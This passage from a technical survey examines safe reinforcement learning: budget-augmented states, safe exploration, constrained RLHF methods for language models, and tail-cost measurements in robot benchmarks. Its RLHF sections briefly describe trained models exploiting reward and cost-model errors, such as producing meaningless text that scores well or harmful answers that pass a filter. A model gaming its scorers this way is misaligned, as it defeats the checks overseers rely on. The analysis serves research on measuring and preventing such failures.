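The methods of McMahan and Zhu need a finite list of states. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar idea to neural-network policies. It adds the remaining budget, z, to the state. This budget starts at B, and each step subtracts the cost just incurred. The method also allows for discounting, which changes only the update. While z is at least zero, the agent earns its usual reward. Once z is negative, the agent receives a penalty of n at every step instead. Any standard learning algorithm can train a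 policy on this modified task, because only the environment has changed.

The main theorem assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. If some policy can solve the modified task without ever incurring the penalty, then the best policy for that task stays within budget with probability 1 and earns the most reward of all policies that do. The other assumptions are technical and mostly mild. For example, the dynamics must change continuously with the state and action, and Sootla and colleagues mention that Gaussian dynamics qualify. But Gaussian noise can be arbitrarily large, so in many such tasks every policy has some chance of exceeding the budget. Every policy then has an infinitely bad score, and the theorem doesn't apply.

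No learning algorithm can work with an infinite penalty, so in practice n is finite. Sootla and colleagues prove that the best achievable score approaches the infinite-penalty one as n grows, but for any given n, the best policy may still take risks. Suppose n = 200, a value they use in one of their tasks, and an action earns an extra reward of 1 but might exceed the budget. With 40 steps left to be penalised, taking the action increases the expected score if the probability of exceeding the budget is below roughly 0.0125%. With one step left, that threshold rises to about 0.5%, so a finite penalty is weakest near the end of an episode. The formula as printed also checks the budget before each step, so in an episode of fixed length, exceeding the budget at the very last step would go unpenalised unless the software checks again afterwards.

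The theorem concerns the best policy for the modified task, which training may not find. It guarantees nothing about training itself, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't address violations during learning. The learner has no baseline and discovers the effect of exceeding the budget by exceeding it.

Since the budget is only the starting value of z, one policy can learn to handle many budgets. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the starting budget as the learner improves, to make training safer. The paper claims only that such a schedule can reduce violations, not prevent them. A learner with a known W could instead use z as an input and the worst-case rule as a filter. If W was correct, z would never become negative and the learner would not need a penalty.

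Including the cost in the state doesn't by itself give a strict guarantee. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, apply a similar method to tasks that never restart, where the constraint limits the long-run average cost. They track the accumulated violation and cap how steeply the penalty rises with it, because an unlimited penalty would spoil their regret bound. Over T steps, both the regret and the total violation grow like √T. For a million steps, that allows a total violation on the order of 1,000, and low-cost steps can offset high-cost ones.

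### Limits on every step

A limit on each step makes exploration harder in one respect. With a budget for the whole episode, the learner can reserve one unit to find out what an unfamiliar action costs. If no step may cost more than 0.5, it can't even once try an action that might cost 1. It needs some way to infer the cost of untried actions from actions it already knows to be safe.

Shi and colleagues assume that costs and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features, so each observation provides information about similar transitions. Their learner starts with a "seed safe subgraph", which consists of the states that a known safe policy can reach, the actions it takes there, and the known cost of one transition at each step. They consider some such starting point necessary.

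To avoid dead ends, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the episode and keeps only actions whose possible next states all appear safe. With d features, its regret is of order dH³√(dK)/Δ, where Δ is a safety parameter of the problem. A lower bound of order H/Δ² shows that some dependence on Δ is unavoidable.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) relies on smoothness instead. Its example is a Mars rover with a known model of where each move will take it but no map of which ground is safe. The rover starts with a set of safe locations and a known limit on how fast safety can change with distance. If that limit is 2 units per metre and a location is at least 1 unit above the safety threshold, everything within half a metre is safe too. The rover adds a new location to the set only if it can also get there and back through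 safe ground.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover is safe at every step. The proof is again by induction, showing that each location the rover adds is safe if the earlier ones were. In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, the algorithm had no safety violations and found nearly three times as many safe locations as an earlier method. However, the guarantee depends on an assumed limit on the rate of change, which a sharp rock or sudden drop could exceed. Each move has only one possible outcome, so the rover avoids the problem of unknown next states, which Shi and colleagues had to rule out by assumption.

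The remaining-budget conversion of Wachi and colleagues lets a per-step method enforce a budget for the whole episode. Their theory assumes that the best policy stays below the limit by some fixed margin at every step. The best policy in the two-step task violates this assumption because it uses all 5 remaining units.

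## Language models: a reference model and harm averaged over prompts

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, an episode is one response to one prompt (the text a user enters). The model writes the response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is an action. The expected cost is therefore an average over different people's prompts as well as over the randomness in the model's responses.

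In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}),$$

where r(x,y) is the predicted reward of response y to prompt x. The reference model π_ref is usually the model as it was before this stage. The penalty, weighted by β, discourages the new model from moving far from it in KL divergence.

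### Why the reference is not a safe baseline

The reference model has the same place in this formula as a baseline policy, but its purpose is to preserve language quality and stop the trained model from exploiting errors in the reward model. Nobody has to show that the reference is safe first, and often it isn't. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) started from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. People labelled 53.08% of its responses harmful on their evaluation prompts, many of which they designed to test safety. If the budget allowed 1% of responses to be harmful, Alpaca-7B's margin m would be about −0.52, so methods that need a positive margin could not start from it.

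Staying close to the reference also rules out very little. A policy at a finite KL divergence from its baseline never does what the baseline never does, but a language model gives every token some probability, so there is no harmful response that it never gives. (Some software discards unlikely tokens during generation. That excludes some responses, but because they are improbable, not because they are harmful.)

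Rare responses can become common even when the new model diverges only modestly from the reference. Suppose the reference gives harmful responses 0.1% of the time, and the new model's divergence from it is 0.025 per token, or 5 over 200 tokens. The new model could then give harmful responses about 80% of the time.

The penalty sets no limit on the divergence. The policy that maximises the formula multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^{r/β}. With β = 0.1, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative odds by about 22,000. If the reference gives a harmful response once in 10,000 tries, and that response's reward is one unit higher than the harmless alternative's, the new model would give it about 69% of the time.

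### Safe RLHF and the average over prompts

Dai and colleagues added a separate cost. Following the labelling scheme of *BeaverTails* (2023), annotators marked a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech or financial crime. They also ranked responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A cost model C then learned from the harmlessness data by minimising

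$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr) - \ln\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr),$$

where y₁ is the more harmful response, s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}). The first term pushes the more harmful response's score above the other's. The other two push harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues first write a realised-cost constraint on the score, requiring C ≤ 0 for every response to every prompt. Because this is difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they instead limit the average score over prompts and responses. During training, they adjust a penalty on cost according to a moving average of the scores. Later work has often kept the average. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) relaxes the strict constraint for a similar reason, and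 *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the averaged constraint to multimodal models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable one.

The change matters a great deal because scores can be negative. Suppose 900 responses score −1 and 100 harmful ones score +8. The average is

$$\frac{900\times(-1) + 100\times 8}{1000} = -0.1,$$

so the model meets a limit of zero although 10% of its responses are harmful. If the harmless responses scored −4 instead, a third of all responses could score +8. A more emphatic refusal of one request thus makes room for a harmful answer to another.

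The 100 harmful responses might also all be answers to the same kind of request, in which case anyone who makes that request gets a harmful answer every time. The average also depends on which prompts the developer includes. Adding 1,000 easy prompts with responses that score −1 would lower the average from −0.1 to −0.55 without changing the model. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix of prompts before each round of training.

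After three rounds, people labelled only 2.45% of responses harmful, and both human and GPT-4 judges found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. The limit on the average score was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, and from the second round the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. The improvement therefore reflects the stricter limit and better data as well as the constraint itself. The method does not guarantee that the average score, or the score of any single response, will stay within the limit.

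In these experiments, the responses generated during training went to scoring models and paid annotators, not to users. The main concern is therefore harm from the finished model, whereas a robot can do damage while it learns.

### Penalising each harmful response

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for cases where harmless responses offset harmful ones. In its example, scores of −10 and +5 average −2.5, though the response scoring +5 is unsafe. The paper's method, RePO, penalises max{C, 0} for each response, so a negative score can't offset a positive one. In the example with 1,000 responses, the average penalty is 0.8 before weighting, however low the other 900 scores are.

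In each update, RePO sorts a batch of responses by the sign of their scores. It trains on the harmless responses only to increase the reward, and on the harmful ones also to reduce the cost, with a weight λ that never decreases. Safe RLHF, by contrast, keeps lowering the scores of responses that are already harmless, which may make the model less helpful.

Peng and colleagues prove that the penalised problem is equivalent to requiring C ≤ 0 for every response, provided that λ can grow without limit. But a model that gives every token some probability can't meet that requirement if any possible response has a positive score, so neither problem has a solution for such a model. In practice, the algorithm caps λ and works from sampled responses, so it reduces harmful responses but doesn't guarantee that there are none.

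The results for Alpaca-7B were:

| Model | Average score | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |

Safe RLHF's average score was far below zero, yet more than 9% of its responses had positive scores. On a second model, Llama3.2-3B, the cost model rated 76.74% of responses safe after Safe RLHF and 91.46% after RePO. RePO again had the better helpfulness score.

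The cost model that produced the 96.08% figure also supplied the training signal, so GPT-4's 72.03% is more independent. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure the cost model's error, because GPT-4 judged a largely different set of prompts. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF comparison used a model that its developers had already released, so the penalty may not account for all of RePO's advantage.

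### High confidence in an average

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keep the average but test it before releasing the model. Their method, HC-RLHF, first trains a model under a pessimistic constraint, which adds a multiple of the scores' standard deviation to their average. It then scores responses to m prompts that it set aside beforehand, and accepts the model only if

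$$\text{average score} + t\,\frac{\text{standard deviation}}{\sqrt{m}} \le \tau,$$

where τ is the limit and t depends on the accepted error probability δ. If the model fails, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found".

The theorem limits to δ the probability of returning a model whose expected score is above τ. It assumes that the sample average is normally distributed, which is reasonable for large m, and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. (The printed algorithm compares the bound with zero even when τ is negative, so for stricter limits the theorem needs the corrected test above.)

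The test can accept the model with 10% harmful responses. The model's scores have a standard deviation of 2.7. With δ = 0.1 and 1,000 test responses in the same proportions, the upper bound is about +0.01, and the model narrowly fails. With 4,000, the average is more certain, so the bound falls to about −0.05 and the model passes, even though 10% of its responses are still just as harmful.

"No Solution Found" counts as safe in the proof because the algorithm has released nothing. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues mention that a developer may then revert to the base model. That fallback would be safe only if the base model were safe, and the reference models in these experiments were not.

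In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model whose average harm was too high. Thirty independent successes would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, and these trials were not fully independent because they resampled the same data. Every candidate passed the test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject a bad model.

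In a single trial at each of five limits, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Meeting them did not seem to make HC-RLHF's responses less helpful. When GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. It rated HC-RLHF's more harmless in 46% and Safe RLHF's in 29%.

A bigger problem is that the training does not tie a score of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with only the first term of Safe RLHF's formula. That term depends on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. A confident statement that the average score is below zero therefore does not correspond to any particular level of harm.

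### Comparing the whole distribution with the reference

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the mean cost and aims to make the new model no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. A model that achieved this would have a CVaR no higher than the reference's at any level. The comparison is only with the reference, so if the reference was harmful in just over half of its responses, a new model could pass and still be harmful in nearly half.

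The paper's method, RAD, enforces a weaker condition. It lines up the two sets of scores from lowest to highest, adds up the gaps where the new model's score is lower, ignores those where it is higher, and requires the total to reach a target. Suppose the reference model scores −1 in 90% of responses and +8 in the rest, while the new model scores −3 and +30 in the same proportions. The total gap is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which would meet a target of 1, although the worst tenth is far worse and the average has risen from −0.1 to 0.3. The paper acknowledges that meeting the target doesn't guarantee the intended condition. A version that gives more weight to the highest scores addresses the problem. If all the weight were on the worst tenth, the total gap in this example would be zero and the new model would fail.

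Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues report that RAD's responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, including on types of prompts outside the training data, and that RAD was competitive on helpfulness. Other methods apply CVaR to reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that maximises the average reward of the worst fraction of responses. This improves the lowest-reward responses but sets no limit on harm, and a low-reward response may be unhelpful rather than harmful.

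### A budget that runs down during generation

InferenceGuard, the method of Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, leaves the model unchanged and controls how it generates each response. It keeps track of the remaining budget, as Sauté RL does, and searches for a response that stays within it:

1. The model writes, for example, 128 alternative continuations of 32 tokens each.
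2. The method gives a heavy penalty to continuations that have used up the budget. In one version, a small network called a critic also predicts whether the finished response will stay within budget.
3. If no continuation passes, the method tries again, avoiding the tokens that it has just tried.
4. It keeps the best quarter, extends them in the same way, and finally returns the best complete response.

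The theorem extends Sauté RL's guarantee to language models, but it again covers only the best policy under an infinite penalty. A search through 128 samples may not find that policy, and the printed algorithm continues with the candidates it has even if none of them passes on the last attempt. The proof also requires nonnegative costs, whereas most of the average scores reported in the experiments are negative.

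Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 and tested the method on Alpaca-7B and on Beaver-7B-v3, a model trained with Safe RLHF:

| Model | Within budget | Average cost | Reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 29.47% | 1.33 | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca-7B, InferenceGuard with critic | 91.04% | −1.01 | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | 75.89% | −2.89 | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver-7B-v3, InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | −2.94 | 10.27 | 39 |

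With the method called "almost surely safe", about 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses still exceeded the budget. About a quarter of Beaver-7B-v3's original responses were over budget, which could not be seen from the average cost. The method eliminated all of these violations in the test while hardly changing that average.

InferenceGuard raised the reward of both models, but on Alpaca-7B a simpler search with the same budget check reached a reward of 8.69, with 61.79% of responses within budget. InferenceGuard was therefore safer than that search but somewhat less helpful. Its larger drawback is time, since each response took more than 30 times as long. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) also leaves the model unchanged and applies Safe RLHF's trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

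A fixed refusal would be a better baseline than the reference model. If the system withholds each response until it is complete, it can score the response and replace it with the refusal whenever the score exceeds the limit. If the refusal itself is within the limit, every response the user sees is too. This is the do-nothing baseline again, and it has the same weakness, because a refusal can do harm when someone urgently needs help.

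### What the scores leave out

Even a rule that requires C ≤ 0 for every response controls only the cost model's score. In the third round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified 85.88% of test responses correctly. Suppose a cost model is right 86% of the time for both harmful and harmless responses, and half of 1,000 responses are harmful. It would give negative scores to 430 harmless responses and 70 harmful ones. A filter that let through only responses with negative scores would guarantee C ≤ 0 every time, but 14% of the responses it let through would be harmful.

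Searching can make this worse. If all 128 candidate answers to a dangerous request were harmful, about 18 would pass on average, and the search would choose the one with the highest reward. Peng and colleagues report that they had to scale the two training signals carefully, partly to keep the model from producing meaningless text that scores well. In tests by Ji and colleagues, one method that used the cost model to select each token kept 98.4% of Beaver-7B-v3's responses within budget, but its average reward was 0.01.

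The confidence bound in HC-RLHF accounts for sampling error in the test but not for the cost model's errors, which scoring more responses does not reduce. The same test could use human labels instead, with a cost of 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. The model with 100 harmful responses in 1,000 would then exceed any budget below 10%. If people labelled 299 randomly chosen responses and found none harmful, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of responses are harmful.

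Labels are still judgements, and in the Safe RLHF project the annotators' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%. The conclusion would also hold only for the kinds of prompts in the sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues warn that users may reword harmful requests to evade detection and requests that were rare during training may become common.

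## What measurements of episode costs show

Benchmarks usually include only mean costs, so they seldom show how often trained policies have very costly episodes. Tetteh and Fleming recorded the cost of every test episode for several widely used algorithms.

### Five standard algorithms in navigation

The experiments used Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In PointGoal1, a small robot has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and PointGoal2 is a harder version. In PointButton1, the robot has to press the right button among fixed and moving obstacles. Episodes last up to 1,000 steps, each violation adds 1 to the cost, and the budget is 25.

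Three of the algorithms (SAC-, TRPO- and PPO-Lagrangian) adjust a penalty on cost as they train. The other two are CPO and a related method, FOCOPS. After a million training steps, Tetteh and Fleming ran each final policy for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. In the table, "worst tenth" is the CVaR at 10%, which is the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

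| Task | Algorithm | Training runs | Reward | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Worst tenth's share of all cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 24% |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 23% |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 26% |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 42% |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 73% |
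| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 40% |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 89% |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 29% |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 45% |

The worst tenth of episodes cost between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Only CPO's result fits the paper's title, *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, because the other eight also exceed the budget on average. For the three policies that earned about 25, the tail isn't the main problem. SAC-Lagrangian's mean cost would still have been about 36 if the worst tenth of its episodes had cost nothing.

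CPO met the mean budget but earned little reward. The clearest similar cases in the rest of the study are from the PointPush1 task, where SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 but a cost of 76 in its worst tenth of episodes. Another algorithm had corresponding costs of 20 and 204. Both earned almost no reward. The study therefore has no clear example of a navigation policy that performs its task well and meets the mean budget but is dangerous in its worst episodes.

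Each row is based on one to four training runs, and the results can depend heavily on the implementation. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, had already tested three of these algorithms on PointGoal1 with the same budget. Their SAC-Lagrangian policies earned 25.7 at a mean cost of 57, close to the later figures. But their TRPO-Lagrangian policies earned −1.6, compared with 25.7 in the later results, and their CPO policies had a mean cost of 43, well over the budget, compared with 19. They used three training runs and only ten test episodes, so some of the difference may be chance.

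None of the five algorithms received a known safe policy, so these results don't test methods such as OptPess-LP or S-OPS. The results also come from the finished policies, not from episodes during training.

### Stronger constraints

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stronger constraint on PointGoal1:

- A learned critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid hazards. In states where it predicts that the robot can't, the policy ignores reward and minimises danger.
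- The policy observes its remaining budget, as in Sauté RL.
- The penalty on cost depends on the worst recent episodes instead of the average.
- A critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost for each action, and the policy pays a penalty on the upper part of that distribution.

None of the approaches brought the worst tenth of episodes within the cost budget. As the constraints became stricter, reward fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst tenth stayed above roughly 130 and often rose. The two approaches repeated on PointButton1 failed in the same way, with worst-tenth costs of 200 to 420. The archive holds 38 training runs, but each is a different configuration with a single random seed, and only 17 policies went through the standard test.

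Despite this failure, a safe tail seems possible in PointGoal1. The hazards there don't move, so a robot that starts outside them and stays put should incur no cost. The strictly constrained policies earned about as little reward as this do-nothing baseline but incurred far more cost. Training failed to find a safe policy that a person could have written in advance. These runs don't show whether a policy can also earn a good reward on this task while keeping a safe tail.

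The results were much better in locomotion, where a simulated body has to move forward and each step above a speed limit adds 1 to the episode's cost. Tetteh and Fleming's algorithm, OQ-SAC, penalises predicted tail cost and explores optimistically. It kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run on the HalfCheetah, Ant and Hopper tasks, and in four of five runs on Walker2d. The fifth Walker2d run narrowly exceeded the budget, at 28.3.

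The focus on the tail does not seem to explain this success. A variant of OQ-SAC that penalised mean cost was equally safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and on Hopper it earned a reward of 1,246, compared with 877 for the full version. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian had safe tails on Ant and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, the worst tenth of its episodes had a cost of 597, but when the cost budget in training was 10 instead of 25, one run produced a policy that had no cost in the test and earned 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. In these tasks, a stricter limit on the mean could also produce a safe tail.

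### Do safe, high-reward episodes explain the difference?

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail of episode costs can be controlled when a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and high in reward. In 200 test episodes, OQ-SAC stayed within budget in 100% of episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5% on Walker2d, and earned high rewards on both. On PointGoal2, the safe episodes earned almost nothing. On PointButton1, some safe episodes earned a high reward, but they made up only 7% of the test episodes.

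This nearly restates the result. A CVaR constraint implies a chance constraint, so any policy with a safe tail must stay within budget in more than 90% of its episodes. The tail also counts as controlled only if reward stays high, so frequent safe, high-reward episodes are mostly a consequence of success. Their frequency could predict success only if it were measured in a policy trained before the constraint was tightened.

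The study has a little evidence of that kind, and it doesn't favour the idea. A representative SAC-Lagrangian policy on HalfCheetah exceeded a cost of 250 in 85 of 200 episodes, while one on PointButton1 did so in only six. Yet HalfCheetah was the task where other methods found safe tails. The study reports that costs on HalfCheetah fell into separate low and high clusters, whereas those on PointButton1 were more spread out. This evidence is weak because it comes from only one policy per task.

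They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, using one OQ-SAC run for each setting:

| Hazards | Reward | Episodes within budget | Reward in those episodes | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 28.0 | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | −0.4 | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 27.4 | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 27.7 | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 4.9 | 397.2 |

The settings with one, four and eight hazards fit the explanation, because safe episodes become rarer as the tail grows. But the number of safe episodes is a poor guide to how bad the others are. Even with one hazard, when 90% of episodes were safe and earned a high reward, the tail was over budget. With four and 16 hazards, the policies stayed within budget almost equally often, but the costs of their worst tenth of episodes differed by a factor of nearly five.

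The type of task may be a simpler explanation. For each locomotion task, at least one method controlled the tail, but no method did so on any navigation task. A running robot can end a violation by slowing down, and the speed limit is the same in every episode. A navigating robot faces a new layout each time and may keep incurring costs while it finds its way out of a hazard. Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that their data can't separate the effect of the task type from that of the pattern of costs.

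### Training on CVaR

An expected-cost method ought to fail in a task where the riskier route has an acceptable average cost. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues built such a test for ORAC, the algorithm that OQ-SAC adapts (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). In their maze, a short path costs 20 if a guard is present and 2 otherwise, while a longer path always costs 4. With a 15% chance of a guard, the short path's expected cost is

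$$0.15 \times 20 + 0.85 \times 2 = 4.7,$$

which is within the budget of 5. But the worst 5% of episodes on the short path cost 20, so a CVaR constraint at that level rules it out.

SAC-Lagrangian took the short path in all ten training runs. WCSAC, an earlier method that constrains CVaR, found the long path in six runs. In the others it explored too cautiously and could get stuck without taking either path. ORAC found the long path every time. When the chance of a guard was 10%, WCSAC succeeded in three runs and ORAC in eight.

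ORAC does better because, while exploring, it favours actions whose cost *might* be low. OptPess-LP stays within budget because it is pessimistic about cost, and ORAC's optimism offers no comparable protection during learning.

The same researchers also tested modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1, with a budget of 10 and ten training runs per method. The number after each method's name is the fraction of worst episodes that it constrained. These are the results for PointGoal1:

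| Method | Reward | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| WCSAC, 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| ORAC, 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
| ORAC, 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

ORAC brought the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes down to the budget of 10 while earning only 7% less than SAC-Lagrangian. On PointButton1, the worst quarter was slightly over budget at 12.7. These results are far better than those of Tetteh and Fleming, who required the worst tenth to be safe, but that stricter requirement can't explain the whole gap. If the worst quarter averages 10, the worst tenth can average at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget, whereas Tetteh and Fleming never got below 4.4 times in the standard version of PointGoal1. ORAC probably benefited from easier conditions, since its episodes had 400 coarser steps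 and it trained for five million steps instead of one million.

Controlling the tail reduced reward much more in a simulation where a building must stay comfortable through random power cuts. Compared with SAC-Lagrangian, ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes from 861 to 703, within the budget of 720, but the reward, which measures the building's demand on the electricity grid, fell from −606 to −1,299. SAC-Lagrangian's average cost over all episodes also exceeded the budget, so meeting the ordinary expected-cost constraint would have caused part of this loss.

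A CVaR constraint can also apply to steps instead of episodes. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) limits the average cost of the worst fraction β of steps. In its navigation tasks, each step costs either 0 or 1. If a fraction q of steps are unsafe, and q is no larger than β, the worst fraction β has an average cost of q/β. The constraint is therefore a strict limit on mean cost. It depends only on how common unsafe steps are, not on whether they all fall in a few episodes.

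Their final policies nevertheless had zero cost on all four navigation tasks, including PointGoal1, PointButton1 and PointPush1, where Tetteh and Fleming's methods failed. The reward was 13.6 on PointGoal1 and 2.6 on PointButton1, compared with 21.9 and 24.3 for an unconstrained learner. Training took five to ten million steps. However, the figures are averages over the last ten episodes, and a policy with a 10% chance of disaster in each episode would still have a 35% chance of completing ten episodes without one.

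*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) adjusts the penalty according to the CVaR of recent episodes but reports only mean costs for the finished policies. If costs are never negative, the worst tenth of episodes can't average more than ten times the overall mean, so a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees that their average stays within a budget of 25. Three of the paper's ten tasks meet this condition, all of them locomotion tasks. On PointGoal1, the mean of 16.9 allows the worst tenth to average as much as 169.

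They also proved that errors matter more in the tail. If the learner's estimates of the cost distribution have a root-mean-square error of δ, its CVaR estimate for the worst fraction α can be off by up to δ/√α. An error of 5 could shift the estimate for the worst tenth by about 16.

WCSAC's results varied widely across three studies, so a method's name is a poor guide to its performance. McCarthy and colleagues changed how WCSAC approximates risk, and their version controlled the tail of the cost distribution fairly well. Tetteh and Fleming's implementation kept the tail safe on only two of four locomotion tasks. Eckel and colleagues found that even the mean cost exceeded its budget on all three of their Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

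### What papers on baseline methods report

Experiments with methods that start from a known safe policy mostly report mean episode costs, as SOOPER's do. The main results of Vignola and colleagues include error bars, but these show variation among three to five repetitions of the whole learning process, not among episodes. The bars could be narrow even if every repetition produced a policy that hit the obstacle in one in ten episodes.

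SAILR's results are more informative because its cost is whether an episode fails, so the number of failures gives the whole distribution of episode costs. Wachi and colleagues also checked individual episodes against the budget when they tested MASE, which relies on an emergency stop instead of a baseline.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares several approaches, including one that hands control to a separate recovery policy. Its learning curves show rewards and cost rates, but not how the cost varied between episodes.

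Publishing the spread of episode costs would take little extra work. Wendl and colleagues ran 128 episodes for each SOOPER policy, which is enough to roughly estimate the costs in the worst tenth of episodes.

An average also hides how long an agent stays unsafe without a break. During training, Eckel and colleagues recorded the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode. In the last third of training on PointGoal1, this share was 39% for TRPO-Lagrangian and 10% for SAC-Lagrangian, counting only the worst tenth of the training batches. Yet TRPO-Lagrangian's final policies had less than half the mean cost of SAC-Lagrangian's. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TRPO-Lagrangian, because the measure takes the worst episode in each batch, and its batches contained ten episodes while SAC-Lagrangian's contained one.

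### What testing can establish

Suppose that a fixed policy exceeds its budget with probability p, independently in each episode. It gets through n test episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Episodes without a violation | Highest plausible violation rate |
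|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01% |

A policy that completes 100 episodes without a violation could still have a violation rate of about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 episodes without a violation, or about 4,740 if one violation occurs. If each episode is a ten-minute drive, 2,995 episodes take about 500 hours.

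A safe tail can be even harder to certify, because a few extreme episodes can dominate it. On HalfCheetah, OQ-SAC had no cost in any of its 100 test episodes per run. But a policy that breaks the speed limit at all 1,000 steps in 1% of episodes, and never in the rest, would have a 37% chance of the same result. Its true worst-tenth average is 100, four times the budget. Showing with 95% confidence that the worst-tenth average is within budget would take about 1,200 episodes without any cost. The tests are therefore better at exposing unsafe policies than at certifying safe ones, and the navigation failures Tetteh and Fleming report are too large to be explained by a few unlucky episodes.

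The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those in which the policy will run, and that nobody used the test to choose the policy. If a developer tests 20 policies for 100 episodes each, and every policy has a true violation rate of 3%, there is a 62% chance that at least one will have no violations. Reporting only that policy would be misleading.

A learner that changes its policy after every episode never produces 100 episodes from the same policy. Its training record can still support a claim about the average. If p_k is the probability that episode k exceeds the budget, given everything that happened before it, then

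$$\Pr\left(\text{no violation in } K \text{ episodes, although } \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ge 3\right) \le e^{-3} \approx 5\%.$$

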